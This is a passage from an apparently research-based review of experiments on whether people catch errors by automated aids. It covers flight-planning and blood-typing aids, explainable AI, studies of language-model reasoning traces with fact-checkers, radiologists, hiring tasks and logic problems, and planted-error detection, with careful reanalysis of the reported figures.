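Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. That test may be too strict, because stopping at the analysis also has drawbacks. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments. As systems automated more of a task, people's routine performance improved and their workload fell, but they coped worse when the automation failed and understood the situation less well. These losses were most likely when the automation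 moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the system fails. Suppose that a correct recommendation raises performance by 10 points and a correct status display raises it by 7, while a wrong recommendation lowers it by 40 points and a wrong status display by 20. If r is the share of cases in which the system is right, the two displays do equally well on average when

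3 × r = 20 × (1 − r)

The left side is the gain from showing a recommendation when the system is right, and the right side is the loss when it is wrong. The two are equal when r = 20 / 23, or about 87 per cent. On average, a system that is right 80 per cent of the time would therefore do better showing status only, while one that is right 95 per cent of the time would do better with recommendations. These numbers are invented, and an average is a poor guide where a single failure can crash an aircraft. But the calculation shows that results from a test with many wrong outputs may not carry over to a system that seldom fails.

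### Pilots who looked at the alternatives and took the bad route

In an experiment on flight planning, professionals received a poor suggestion along with nearly everything they needed to reject it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute aircraft around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten of them to each of three versions of a planning program.

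Pilots with the sketching version drew every route themselves, one leg at a time, and the program calculated fuel, arrival time and suitable altitudes. Pilots with the on-request version could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the program for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had the same tools and also suggested a route at the start of each case. All three versions gave access to the same weather maps.

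In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the planned route, and the program's suggested route passed north of it. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the on-request and automatic groups took the suggested route, compared with two in the sketching group. Six of the sketching pilots chose a route that stayed further from the storm.

Layton and colleagues traced this difference to one decision. To draw the next leg, the sketching pilots had to zoom in on the point where the aircraft could turn south, and there they saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. Several of them then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on the national map and thought it looked fine. The researchers had expected this kind of effect in general but did not foresee it in this case. They remarked that, like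 the pilots with the automatic version, they hadn't thought hard enough about the uncertain weather.

Both routes were reasonable in that case. In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program's first suggestion was poor. It led east, between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge, and very close to the forecast position of an intense storm cell. The program chose this route because it did not account for possible errors in the forecast. A route to the west was better, and the program would have suggested it if the user had relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and precipitation.

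| Third case, ten pilots per group | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the weather radar | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Layton and colleagues stress that four pilots in ten accepted the poor suggestion when it appeared automatically. They report no significance test for these choices, and the groups are very small. If the version of the aid made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between one pilot in ten and four in ten would occur about 30 per cent of the time. The evidence for a difference in the first case is much stronger, although no route in that case was a mistake.

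Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out alternatives to the suggestion, more than in either of the other groups, so they did not accept it blindly. Several drew the western route but rejected it solely because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. Seeing no other option, they returned to the eastern route, the poor choice, without testing it in a similar way. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

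The pilots did examine the evidence, but they were more critical of the competing option than of the suggested one. Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow a label for this because it does not explain which feature of the display misled the pilots.

A short explanation can be accurate but omit the step that a reviewer needs to question. The pilots had seen a notice that the program based its suggested route on limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. This was true, but the notice left out that the program treated the forecast as certain, and this assumption made the route dangerous.

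Making people do the work themselves had drawbacks too. In the second case, four sketching pilots went south around a storm, where headwinds added about eight minutes to the flight and increased fuel use by about 3 per cent. Three sketching pilots had never opened the wind display. In the third case, one sketching pilot detoured so far east that he used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required. Another chose each leg separately, never compared whole routes, and ended up on the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the program.

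### An aid that criticises the user's work

Medical technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood by testing it against red cells with known properties and ruling out one antibody after another. A mistake can lead to a dangerous transfusion. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, published online in 2020 but apparently from the 1990s) reports a pilot study of two computer aids for this task, with 32 certified technologists. One aid completed parts of the analysis when a technologist asked it to. The other monitored the technologist's own analysis and commented when it detected an apparent error. The aid that completed parts of the analysis led to 29 per cent more errors than the aid that commented.

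That figure is relative, so if technologists made ten errors with the criticising aid, they would make about 13 with the other one. It also doesn't measure whether either aid was better than none. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995), technologists who used a criticising system misdiagnosed significantly less often across four cases than technologists who had no support.

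One of the four cases required knowledge the program lacked, so its criticism could not be fully reliable. Even there, the technologists with the program tended to do better, though the authors call this only a trend. They contrast it with the difficulty people usually have in recovering from a partly automated system's faulty reasoning. They explain that a technologist who is doing the task herself "has a basis for judging the computer's reasoning". She has just examined the evidence for the step the program criticizes, so she can compare the criticism with her own reasons.

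The call workers in Allegheny County who overrode wrong risk scores had also formed their own view of the case, from listening to the caller. The criticising aid makes forming a view first part of the procedure. But the expert then does the analysis herself instead of reviewing a finished one, so the organisation saves much less of her time. The result supports having experts do the analysis and a machine check it, and gives only indirect support to having experts check the machine's analysis.

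### Explanations of machine-learning predictions

Most modern models learn from data, so they have no hand-written rules to display. Their predictions may depend on millions of numbers that mean nothing to a user. Researchers responded with explainable AI, a family of methods that give people reasons for a model's output. Some highlight the words or parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, while others use a model simple enough to show in full. The developers hoped that people would then accept good predictions and reject bad ones.

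In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether people make better decisions when an AI system explains its recommendations. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from a system about as accurate as people were. The system's help improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

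The explanations themselves may be at fault, since highlighted words give only a rough idea of what a model computed. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) avoided that problem in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied each feature, such as floor area or number of bathrooms, by a fixed weight and added up the results. Both groups used the same model, but one group saw its weights and the other saw only its prediction. The weights shown were the ones the model used, so the display was as faithful as MYCIN's.

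When the model used only a few features, participants who saw its weights were better at predicting its price estimates. But seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. For example, the model badly overestimated the price of a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, an odd combination that a participant might notice. The researchers suspect that the weights gave people too much to take in, so they paid less attention to the apartment.

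This differs from the experience with TEIRESIAS, where the expert already knew an answer was wrong and looked for the cause one rule at a time, in a field he knew. The people pricing apartments were not specialists and had no warning that a particular prediction was wrong. A faithful display can therefore make errors harder to notice, even though it can help people find the cause of an error they already know about.

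Expertise alone did not solve the problem either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray regions that had supposedly influenced the model.

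| AI assistance | Change in diagnostic accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that heatmaps are a weak defence, though the data are compatible with anything from slight additional harm to a gain of about 7 points. When a heatmap marked an area irrelevant to the diagnosis, clinicians still had to recognise this as a sign of a faulty model, and many did not know that an AI system could be biased in this way.

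*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Because the analysis measured overall performance, it can't show whether explanations had no effect or helped with some errors while causing others.

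Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This correlation is not evidence that people detect errors better when a system is more explainable.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) observes that explainable AI is no longer a primary focus of healthcare AI research, although researchers first proposed it to help clinicians decide when to rely on a system. The paper presents the disappointing results as part of a wider problem with studies of decision support, which concentrate on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance and may miss what clinicians need. This is a reasonable criticism of how studies judge whether an aid is useful, but they still need to measure reliance to find out whether experts can catch a system's errors.

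### Evidence before a verdict and reasons after it

When the aids were wrong, users did best with those that left them a judgement to make. Pilots who had only a status display still had to choose a response to the ice, and technologists with the criticising aid had to identify the antibody. The explanations in the machine-learning experiments instead supported an answer that the participant could already see.

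People who see evidence without a recommendation have to work out what it means, and may reach a conclusion that conflicts with the system's. Once they see a recommendation, it is easier to check only whether anything is obviously wrong with it, and a plausible reason can quickly satisfy them. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, which tested the flight-planning designs with 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, reports that an early suggestion can influence how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. If so, inviting people to look at the evidence afterwards may not fully undo the effect, because they will still have the suggestion in mind.

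*Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a paper on AI support for pilots, cites research that treats recommendation-centred design as a core cause of inappropriate reliance. The paper explores supporting the pilot's own decision process instead.

Still, none of these experiments isolates the effect of the order in which people saw things. Sarter and Schroeder's two displays differed in content. The sketching pilots saw no suggestion, but they also did more of the work, which made them zoom in on the storm. The on-request and automatic versions come closer to a test of timing, because both could produce the same suggestions but only the automatic version displayed one before the pilot had done anything. Three pilots in ten chose the poor route with the on-request version and four in ten with the automatic one, which is no real difference in groups of that size. A cleaner experiment would give every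 reviewer the same steps and conclusion, and vary only whether they had to commit to a view before seeing the conclusion.

The distinction matters for reasoning traces because they can serve either purpose. A trace usually appears above the answer, so a patient reader could treat it as evidence and reach her own conclusion before seeing the system's. But she can also read the answer first. An analyst who starts with "69 per cent" and then goes back over the steps is in much the same position as the clinicians with their heatmaps.

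## Does showing a language model's reasoning help people reject its wrong answers?

On current evidence, showing a language model's reasoning probably does not help people reject its wrong answers. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared people who saw a model's reasoning with people who saw only its answer. None clearly shows that the reasoning led people to reject more wrong answers, and in one, the people who saw it apparently rejected fewer. The reasoning did raise agreement with the model in one experiment and trust in another, and radiologists who saw it made more correct diagnoses.

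These effects don't tell us whether people caught more errors. For that, we have to look at the cases where the system was wrong.

### Fact-checking with the steps on display

He and colleagues tested their fact-checking pipeline on 233 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged ten claims, each with three parts. The system's overall verdict was right for seven claims and wrong for three. In each of those three, the system had also misjudged at least one part, so anyone who saw the steps and knew what to look for could spot the error.

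Everyone first judged the claim using passages the system had retrieved from Wikipedia. They then saw the system's verdict and could change their answer. One group saw only the verdict on the whole claim. A second group also saw the claim's three parts and the system's verdict on each. A third group saw the same display, but had already judged each part themselves. A fourth group did the same as the third and also rated how useful each passage was, which the researchers hoped would make people read more carefully.

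| | Verdict only | Steps shown | Worked through the steps | Also rated the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all ten claims | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Accuracy when the system was right (seven claims) | 86.5% | 85.7% | 79.7% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy when the system was wrong (three claims) | 34.0% | 24.4% | 34.4% | 32.2% |
| Self-reliance | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The second and third rows are averages of the figures He and colleagues give for each claim. Every answer was either "true" or "false", so accuracy on the three claims with a wrong verdict is also the share of wrong verdicts people rejected.

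People who saw only the system's verdicts rejected about a third of the wrong verdicts. People who also saw the steps rejected about a quarter, and they did no better on the claims that the system got right. Both groups had the same passages to check against, so this comparison is a fair test of the effect of showing the steps.

The results for self-reliance were similar. Self-reliance is usually defined as the share of correct first answers that people keep after the system gives them wrong advice. It averaged 0.73 among people shown only the verdict and 0.47 among those shown the steps, so the second group gave up right answers they had already worked out from the passages more than half the time. The averages are rough because each person had at most three such occasions, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

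He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can be more effective than seeing only the verdict when the system's advice is misleading. The figures for the three misleading claims hardly support this. People who worked through the steps rejected 34.4 per cent of the wrong verdicts, compared with 34.0 per cent for people who saw only the verdict. Working through the steps looks helpful only when compared with being shown them, so it may just undo harm caused by showing them.

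The average also hides large differences between the claims:

| Claim with a wrong verdict | The system's mistake | Accuracy with verdict only | Accuracy after working through the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range and size of a moth, *Teldenia strigosa* | Called a false claim true | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| The Travelling Church, a group of emigrants | Called a false claim true | 59.3% | 62.9% |
| The renaming of the Orient Express company | Called a true claim false | 33.3% | 14.5% |

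Working through the steps helped people when the right answer was "false" and hurt them when it was "true", and this held across the whole experiment. People who worked through the steps called 69 per cent of the false claims false, compared with 66 per cent among those who saw only the verdict. They also called 37 per cent of the true claims false, compared with 25 per cent. Working through the steps therefore mostly made people readier to answer "false", which catches some errors and creates more false alarms.

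This might happen because a claim with three parts is false if any part is false, so every part a person checks is another chance to object. If someone wrongly doubts each true part 10 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, they will reject about 27 per cent of true three-part claims (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). One true claim in the experiment, about a Wampanoag chief who had served in the navy, included a part that the retrieved passages couldn't confirm. Accuracy on it was 80 per cent among people who saw only the verdict and 50 per cent among those who had to judge each part.

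He and colleagues divided the people who had worked through the steps into two halves by how accurately they had judged those steps. The more accurate half was right on 70 per cent of the claims overall, against 58 per cent for the other half, mainly because they more often accepted right advice after starting with a wrong answer. But they were no better at keeping a right answer when the system contradicted it, with self-reliance of 0.56 against 0.55.

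That last comparison wasn't randomised, and three claims are a small basis for conclusions about wrong advice. Most participants also weren't fact-checkers, since 71 per cent said they had little or no relevant knowledge. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether experts can catch errors by reading the reasoning.

### Radiologists who saw the reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years in medicine, to diagnose 20 real patients. The cases came from a public quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing one from a list.

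The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first had no AI system. The second saw a diagnosis by GPT-4 with no explanation or a very short one. The third saw five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, with a brief justification for each. The fourth saw a diagnosis with the steps leading up to it. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| Display | Radiologists | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Accepted a wrong diagnosis that came with a wrong explanation |
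|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the group with the reasoning trace did significantly better than the radiologists without AI. Spitzer and colleagues say this is because the steps helped physicians identify and correct errors in the model's predictions. If they are right, this is the best evidence so far that an open pipeline works as a safeguard.

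However, the last column doesn't fit this explanation. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time if they saw the reasoning and 30.6 per cent of the time if they saw almost none. The bare-diagnosis group also saw some wrong diagnoses whose short explanations contained no error, and accepted 25 per cent of those. Across all of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, radiologists accepted about 28 per cent when they saw a bare diagnosis and 30 per cent when they saw the reasoning.

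The trace appears to protect against wrong answers only when compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the list accepted its first diagnosis in 80 per cent of the cases where both that diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, even though the right diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases with a wrong first choice. A ranked list may be a dangerous format, but that doesn't show that a trace is better than no trace.

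So where did the extra correct diagnoses come from? The 12.2 points are the combined benefit of having GPT-4's diagnosis and seeing its reasoning. To isolate the reasoning, we should compare the trace with the bare diagnosis, and that difference is 7.2 points. Accepting a right diagnosis is the same as getting the case right, so this part of a group's score is:

share of cases solved by accepting GPT-4's answer = share GPT-4 got right × share of those right answers that radiologists accepted

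The paper gives acceptance rates separately for right and wrong explanations, and its percentages fit only one division of the cases between the two. This division implies that radiologists accepted 88.9 per cent of the right diagnoses when they were bare and 92.4 per cent when they came with a trace. The calculation is then:

- bare diagnosis: 0.75 × 0.889 = 66.7 per cent of all cases
- reasoning trace: 0.80 × 0.924 = 73.9 per cent of all cases

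The 7.2-point difference accounts for the whole advantage. About 4.5 points came from GPT-4 getting one more case right when it wrote out its reasoning, and the rest came from the radiologists accepting more of its right answers. Almost none of the difference came from the radiologists correcting its wrong answers.

The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 made four errors in the trace version and five in the bare version, so the radiologists with traces had fewer to correct and may have corrected a slightly larger share of them. The trace group's acceptance rate is also based on only 92 diagnoses, from 23 radiologists judging four errors each. The margin of error for the difference between 28 and 30 per cent is at least 12 points either way, so the traces could have helped or harmed by a meaningful amount without this experiment detecting it.

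Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's differing accuracy with a regression that adjusted for whether its diagnosis and explanation were right. Participants' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with a trace as with a bare diagnosis, which is evidence that the trace did more than make GPT-4 more accurate. But the regression combines cases where GPT-4 was right with cases where it was wrong, so a greater willingness to accept its right diagnoses would produce the same result.

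The researchers also compared the groups on only those cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in every format. Radiologists with traces were right 94.0 per cent of the time, compared with 95.8 per cent for the ranked list, 89.6 per cent for the bare diagnosis and 77.6 per cent without AI. The traces had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI system's support made the most difference. The remaining cases also seem to be mostly easy ones, given how well the unaided radiologists did, so the result is weak evidence for or against the traces helping.

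Another result casts doubt on whether the radiologists checked the steps closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its reasoning contained an error, they accepted the diagnosis 94.0 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent when the reasoning was also sound. They may have noticed the errors and rightly decided that the diagnosis was correct anyway. But readers who relied on the reasoning to judge the diagnosis should have accepted it less often when the reasoning was flawed.

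The traces may still be useful to a radiologist. They appear to have slightly reduced underreliance, and rejecting a correct diagnosis can also harm a patient. But this is not the benefit Spitzer and colleagues claim.

### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

Call workers in Allegheny County were able to override wrong risk scores partly because callers had told them things that were not used to calculate the scores. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested a simple version of that situation in an online experiment, to see whether people would still use their own information after reading the model's reasoning.

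The 752 participants played hiring managers. They saw ten past hiring decisions and then decided whether to hire new candidates, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. In the first 20 rounds they knew each candidate's education and experience, both rated from 1 to 5. In the next 20 they also knew the candidate's "personality fit", supposedly based on an in-person meeting. The AI system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had this third rating, and the researchers told participants this.

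In every round, participants made a decision alone and then a final one after seeing the system's recommendation. The first group saw no reasoning, only an animation with the words "AI is thinking". The second group saw one paragraph of reasoning, and the third saw several paragraphs.

The example that the researchers print shows why the reasoning was hard to fault. It concerns a candidate with an education rating of 1 and an experience rating of 3. The model notes that the company had turned down somebody with the same experience and much better education, and recommends not hiring. Now suppose the new candidate has a personality fit of 5 and the one turned down had a fit of 1. The researchers generated the right answers from a formula that weighted education by 1, experience by 1.2 and fit by 1.5:

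- new candidate: 1 × 1 + 1.2 × 3 + 1.5 × 5 = 12.1
- candidate turned down: 1 × 4 + 1.2 × 3 + 1.5 × 1 = 9.1

The new candidate is now the stronger one, so the comparison no longer supports the recommendation, although every sentence in the reasoning is true. The mistake comes from information the model lacked, and a reader can find it only by supplying the third rating herself.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
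|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI system, without private information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI system, with private information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from private information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups benefited greatly from the private information and followed the system less once they had it. But agreement fell less among people who saw the reasoning. With the private information, they agreed with the system about 4 percentage points more often than people who saw no reasoning. The length of the reasoning made almost no difference to agreement.

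Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. This is plausible, but comparing gains makes the effect look more certain than it is. A gain is accuracy in the second phase minus accuracy in the first, and the researchers say that the reasoning also modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, where following the system was a good idea. If accuracy rose from 60 to 78.2 per cent without reasoning and from 61.5 to 76.5 per cent with it, the gain with reasoning would be 3.2 points smaller, but second-phase accuracy would be only 1.7 points lower. The other 1.5 points would come from higher accuracy in the first phase.

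The higher agreement doesn't prove harm either. In a yes-or-no decision, switching to the system's answer lowers accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases where people switch. That could easily be true in the second phase, because the researchers designed the task to make the system less accurate than a person with all three ratings. But agreement counts people who accept right recommendations as well as wrong ones, so it doesn't measure the rate of overreliance.

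The participants also didn't see the model's original reasoning. It was too long, so the researchers had the model rewrite it. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, written in the first person as if the model were still thinking. For the brief version, they asked for a single line of reasoning that ended in a clear decision, with no statement that the case was difficult. Any doubts or false starts in the original could have disappeared, so the study tested polished summaries written to support an answer. Many people see something similar in commercial products, but the results may not apply to a raw trace in which the model hesitates.

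### Logic problems with a summary or a full trace

The remaining experiment did include raw traces. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 Prolific participants ten multiple-choice logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They had to consult an AI system at least once per problem and could ask it further questions. The researchers chose the problems so that the system would get half of them right.

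One group saw only the system's answer. Another saw the answer and a summary of the reasoning behind it. The third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The button was meant to give people a chance to reach their own conclusion first.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved, out of ten | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
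| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

A participant who copied every answer would have solved five problems. Anything above that requires replacing some of the system's wrong answers with right ones:

problems solved = 5 + wrong answers corrected − right answers abandoned

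People who saw only the answer therefore made an average of 1.18 net corrections (wrong answers corrected minus right answers abandoned), compared with 1.11 for those who saw a summary and 0.46 for those who saw a full trace. These figures assume that the models answered as they had in the researchers' own test. They also combine corrections and losses, so readers of full traces may have missed more of the models' errors or abandoned more of their right answers.

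The summaries give the clearest result. They significantly raised people's trust in the system, but the number of problems solved barely changed.

The result for full traces is harder to interpret because the model changed as well. GPT-5's complete reasoning isn't available to users, so Fernandes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, an open model whose reasoning is. They selected problems on which the two models had the same score, which rules out the simplest explanation, that one group had worse advice. But one model's explanations might still be more persuasive for wrong answers, or less clear for right ones. The full-trace group therefore differed from the answer-only group in which model it used, in seeing the reasoning, and in having to press the button. The researchers acknowledge these problems and regard the summary as the cleaner comparison.

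They argue that the button should, if anything, have helped people think for themselves, so the result for full traces would have been at least as poor without it. That may be right, but it doesn't account for the change of model. A fair test would show some people a model's full trace and others a summary of the same trace.

Participants in all three groups thought they had done much better than they had, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their real scores. They could barely tell which of their answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence was only about 5 to 7 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and neither kind of reasoning significantly changed that. This is a problem for any review process that relies on people checking more closely when they feel unsure.

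People's written responses afterwards suggest that many weren't reading the reasoning to test it. In the full-trace group, 35 per cent described using the system mainly as a source of answers, and another 31 per cent let it guide them through the problem. Only 21 per cent said they had formed their own answer and then compared it with the system's reasoning, compared with 29 per cent in the summary group. One participant in the summary group described what they did after a disagreement: "I checked its reasoning against my own". They kept their original answer unless persuaded. Reviewers ought to use a trace this way, but it seems that only a minority in each group did.

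### Comparing the four experiments

| Study | Participants | What they saw | How often the AI system was right | What happened when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 233 online participants, mostly without fact-checking knowledge | Verdict alone, or verdict with steps | 7 of 10 claims | People rejected 34% of wrong verdicts without steps, 24% with steps shown and 34% after working through them |
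| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Bare diagnosis, ranked list or reasoning trace | 75%, 65% and 80% of 20 cases | Radiologists accepted about 31%, 80% and 30% of wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations |
| Chen and colleagues | 752 online participants, about 60% with some hiring experience | Recommendation with no, brief or extensive reasoning | Less often than a fully informed person | Only indirect evidence: agreement rose from 77% to over 81% when people had information the system lacked |
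| Fernandes and colleagues | 559 online participants | Answer alone, with a summary or after a full trace | 5 of 10 problems | Only indirect evidence: people solved 6.2, 6.1 and 5.5 problems |

The figures in the last column can't be compared across rows. When a claim is either true or false, anyone who rejects a wrong verdict has the right answer, but a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis can still write down another wrong one. So although the radiologists rejected roughly 70 per cent of wrong diagnoses, they weren't necessarily twice as good at catching errors as the fact-checking participants. The useful comparisons are within each row, between people who saw the reasoning and people who didn't.

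None of those four comparisons found that showing the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as we would expect if people were using the steps to tell them apart. The fact-checking steps seem to have increased overreliance, but the traces shown to radiologists left acceptance of wrong diagnoses about the same, so the comparisons don't show that reasoning always increases overreliance.

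Showing the reasoning may have failed to help people reject wrong answers for different reasons in each experiment. In the hiring task, the steps contained no false statement to find. In the fact-checking task, people could see both the system's wrong verdicts on parts of the claim and the passages, so they must have overlooked the error or failed to recognise it. The radiologists knew enough to question a diagnosis, but Spitzer and colleagues didn't ask them to mark faulty steps, so we don't know how many they noticed. An experiment that asks people to point to the error can distinguish these possibilities.

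In the fact-checking and hiring experiments, the system's reasoning drew some participants towards its answer even though they had to commit to their own before seeing it. Older experiments with decision aids suggested that a recommendation shapes how people look at the evidence afterwards, but seeing the system's answer too early can't be the whole explanation here. Committing first may have weakened the effect, but we can't tell by how much because every participant in both experiments had to do it.

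These studies also leave expert reviewers largely untested, since only Spitzer and colleagues recruited professionals working in their own field. Online participants with some relevant background showed no obvious advantage. In the fact-checking experiment, those who reported more fact-checking experience were no more accurate. In the logic experiment, the 39 people who had taken the LSAT before solved slightly fewer problems than the rest (5.6 compared with 6.0), though having taken the exam is far from professional expertise.

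Chen and colleagues suggest that an expert may resist a wrong recommendation because she trusts her own knowledge, or may find it more convincing because it uses the language of her field. The radiologists' results are compatible with both. The traces they read were full of radiology terms, and they accepted nearly a third of the wrong diagnoses, about as many as colleagues who had almost no reasoning to read.

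## Which faulty steps do reviewers find, and which do they miss?

Reviewers often find a step that conflicts with something else in front of them, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a detail that isn't in the image. They more often miss a premise that the trace leaves out. Layout also affects whether people can point to the faulty step, although the two main experiments on it seem to disagree about whether added structure helps.

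These findings come from experiments in which researchers plant an error in a sound trace and ask people to find it.

### Planting an error in a sound trace

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a school problem about a bathroom floor that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. In a correct trace, the width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. A researcher could plant a calculation error by changing 120 to 110, or an omission by deleting the conversion to feet. Because she knows which step she changed, she can score whether people find it. She can also measure false alarms by showing other people the unaltered trace.

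A planted error played no part in producing the answer, so these experiments test how critically people read, not whether real traces show the steps that led to the answer. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. A model that makes an early mistake may build its later steps on it, which keeps the trace consistent, while an edit to a single step can clash with the steps around it. But a real trace may contain several errors, which gives a reader more chances to become suspicious. The researchers also decide how many errors of each type to plant, so an average detection rate depends partly on their choice.

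### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025, later revised), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 online workers one moral scenario each. Each worker saw a photograph, a short description, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The verdict matched the label in an existing test set for half the scenarios and contradicted it for the other half. Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system. Because they each judged only one scenario, they could not learn during the session that errors were common.

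The researchers used a model to identify sentences that the verdict depended on, then planted an error by altering one of them. Suppose a photograph shows a woman leaving a café with an umbrella that, according to the description, belongs to another customer. A sound trace might note that she took the umbrella, that it wasn't hers, that she hadn't asked, and that taking people's property without permission is wrong.

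- An omission deletes a premise, for example that she hadn't asked.
- A contradiction reverses a claim, so that the umbrella is now her own although an earlier line gives it to someone else.
- An invention (the paper calls it a hallucination) adds a plausible detail that is in neither the picture nor the text, such as the owner shouting after her.

| Participants who reported an error | All traces | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label |
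|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invention | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Reviewers reported an error 15.5 per cent of the time when there was none. A contradiction raised the rate of reported errors by about 54 percentage points and an invention by about 51, but an omission raised it by only 24.

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two lines, and an invention by checking the photograph. An omission leaves no false statement to find, so the reader has to work out what the argument needs and notice that part of it is missing. If the missing premise seems obvious, she may supply it herself without realising. In the umbrella example, most people would assume that the woman hadn't asked, so the argument would still read well with that premise left out.

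Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing premise too obvious to mention. They could reasonably have answered that the reasoning contained no error, so the 39 per cent figure may understate how many noticed the gap. The wording of the question may also have lowered the figure, since it didn't mention missing premises. When the researchers put the same general question to a language model, it found 31 per cent of the omissions. Given definitions of the three error types, it found 79 per cent, and its false alarm rate stayed at 20 per cent. When told to look specifically for a missing premise, it found 90 per cent, but its false alarm rate rose to 50 per cent. People might also find more omissions if told what to look for, but the experiment didn't test that.

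### Agreement with the verdict, and a confident tone

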